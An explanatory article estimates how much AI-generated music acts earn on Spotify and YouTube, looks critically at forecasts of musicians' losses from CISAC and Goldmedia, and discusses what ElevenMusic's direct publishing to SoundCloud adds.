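Some AI acts have real audiences. *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists*, a study by the software company Kapwing, estimates that Enlly Blue, a singer in a 1950s style, is the most successful on Spotify, earning $380,800 from 95.2 million plays. The top ten together earned about $2.38 million from roughly 595 million plays, according to Bandwagon Asia's *AI artists have earned an estimated US$6.1 million on Spotify & YouTube*. Adding the leading acts on YouTube brings the estimate to $6.1 million.

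Kapwing estimated earnings without seeing anyone's accounts, by multiplying Spotify plays by $0.004 and using a standard rate of $2.12 per 1,000 views for YouTube. Actual rates vary with the listener's country and subscription, some of the plays may be fake, and the acts' owners may have to share the money with others. The totals cover each act's whole career to date, not a single year.

In a second estimate, the website SlopTracker found 50 AI acts on Spotify and calculated that they had earned $2.7 million from their top songs and could be making about $312,000 a month, according to Bandwagon Asia's *This site exposes how AI artists are cashing in on Spotify*. That averages about $6,200 a month per act. Both estimates include Enlly Blue, so their totals overlap.

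These are good incomes for the people behind a few acts. Under pooled royalties, the money comes from every other musician on the service, in proportion to their plays. With a fixed monthly subscription, the pool would have been about the same size without these acts, so most of the money probably would have gone to other artists. They might not have received all of it, because some listeners might have played less music.

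In September 2025, Spotify said that engagement with AI-generated music was minimal and had no meaningful impact on human artists' plays or revenue, according to ZME Science's *Spotify Concedes AI Is Flooding Its Platform, Deletes 75 Million Songs*. Spotify has an interest in saying so, and AI uploads have grown considerably since then, but Deezer's low figure for genuine plays is consistent with the claim.

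### Spotify's 1,000-play threshold

Spotify's main evidence from 2026 is that tracks that are probably AI-generated are ten times more likely to miss its 1,000-play threshold for earning royalties on the recording. Hürriyet Daily News' *Spotify cracks down on AI-generated ‘slop’* explains that a track has to reach the threshold within 12 months.

The comparison is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If Spotify meant that AI tracks had ten times the probability of missing the threshold, at most 10% of the other tracks can have missed it, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. That seems low for a service with so much little-known music. Spotify may have used a selected group of human tracks, or it may have compared odds. If 60% of human tracks missed the threshold, tenfold odds would mean that about 94% of AI tracks did. Either way, most AI tracks on Spotify probably earn no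 recording royalties.

At Kapwing's rate of $0.004 per play, a track with 999 plays loses just under $4 under the rule. Someone who uploads 10,000 songs that get 500 plays each loses $20,000. But the rule would not have stopped a fraudster with Smith's resources. Two hundred thousand songs need 200 million plays a year to qualify, and his bots produced 80.9 million in one month on a single type of YouTube Music subscription.

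### Forecasts of musicians' income

The most widely quoted figure for future losses comes from CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) forecasts that 24% of music creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. Music Business Worldwide reports that this amounts to €4 billion in 2028 and a total of €10 billion from 2023 to 2028. The figures exclude losses to record companies and publishers.

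CISAC hired the consulting firm PMP Strategy for the study, and Complete Music Update reports that the firm held interviews and workshops with more than 50 industry professionals. The result depends heavily on how much of the market AI music will take. Side-Line's *Generative AI to slash creators’ earnings by €22B by 2028* reports that PMP Strategy projected AI music would take about 20% of streaming services' revenue and 60% of music libraries' revenue by 2028.

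The streaming projection looks high compared with Deezer's figures. Even if every play of an AI track on Deezer were genuine, the share would have to grow almost sevenfold, from 3%, to reach the projected 20%. But the comparison is imperfect because PMP Strategy counted both partly and fully AI-generated works, while Deezer counts only fully generated tracks and keeps them out of recommendations. If many successful musicians use AI for parts of their songs, AI could be involved in 20% of revenue while the money still goes to people who make music for a living, so counting that revenue as a loss to creators would exaggerate the harm.

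The projection for music libraries is more plausible. A company that needs 30 seconds of cheerful guitar for an advertisement rarely cares who plays it, and tools such as ElevenCreative can supply it in a minute, so composers who write that music have more reason to worry than singers with loyal fans.

The research firm Goldmedia prepared a similar forecast for the German and French collecting societies GEMA and Sacem. According to GEMA, it puts 27% of creators' revenue at risk in the medium term. The agreement between the two forecasts is only weak confirmation, because collecting societies paid for both and have an interest in persuading lawmakers that the threat is serious.

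Both studies estimate what musicians may lose rather than measuring what they have lost. To measure actual losses, a researcher could compare musicians' royalties in genres with many AI tracks, such as sleep music, and genres with few, before and after the generators became popular. Streaming services have the necessary data.

### What direct publishing adds

People could already upload ElevenMusic songs to SoundCloud by hand, so the Save to SoundCloud button matters only to the extent that it changes what they do. It changes little for bulk uploaders. Smith was obtaining thousands of songs a week long before any app had such a button, and saving a few minutes matters little to someone whose software handles files automatically. Fraudsters also have good reason to avoid the tool tag.

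Casual users are more likely to respond to direct publishing. Someone who makes a song for a friend's birthday may not bother to export a file and fill in an upload form, but may well press a button to publish it. Direct publishing therefore probably adds songs from people who publish a few each and expect no money.

Even if many ElevenMusic users published to SoundCloud, they would add few tracks compared with what other services receive. Roques reported more than a million ElevenMusic songs a month, or about 33,000 a day. If users sent one in ten to SoundCloud, it would gain about 3,300 a day, while Deezer receives 90,000 AI tracks a day. That would add up to 1.2 million songs a year, or 0.3% of a catalogue of 400 million. Most would presumably get few plays, though they could still add to the clutter in searches and lists of new uploads.

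How many ElevenMusic songs have reached SoundCloud since November 5 is unclear. The company does not publish monthly user numbers, according to Music Business Worldwide, although it reported record growth for 2025. A count of tagged songs would show how many people use the direct route, but not how many of those songs they would have uploaded by hand anyway. To estimate that, SoundCloud would also need to compare manual uploads from ElevenMusic before and after the change, using a detector that recognizes music from ElevenLabs' models. It would then need to separate plays by strangers from plays by the songs' makers and their friends.

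The first months of data could be misleading because Artist Pro subscribers who accepted the free offer on the first day can use ElevenMusic Pro without paying until early February 2027. Some will probably stop using it when their free period ends.
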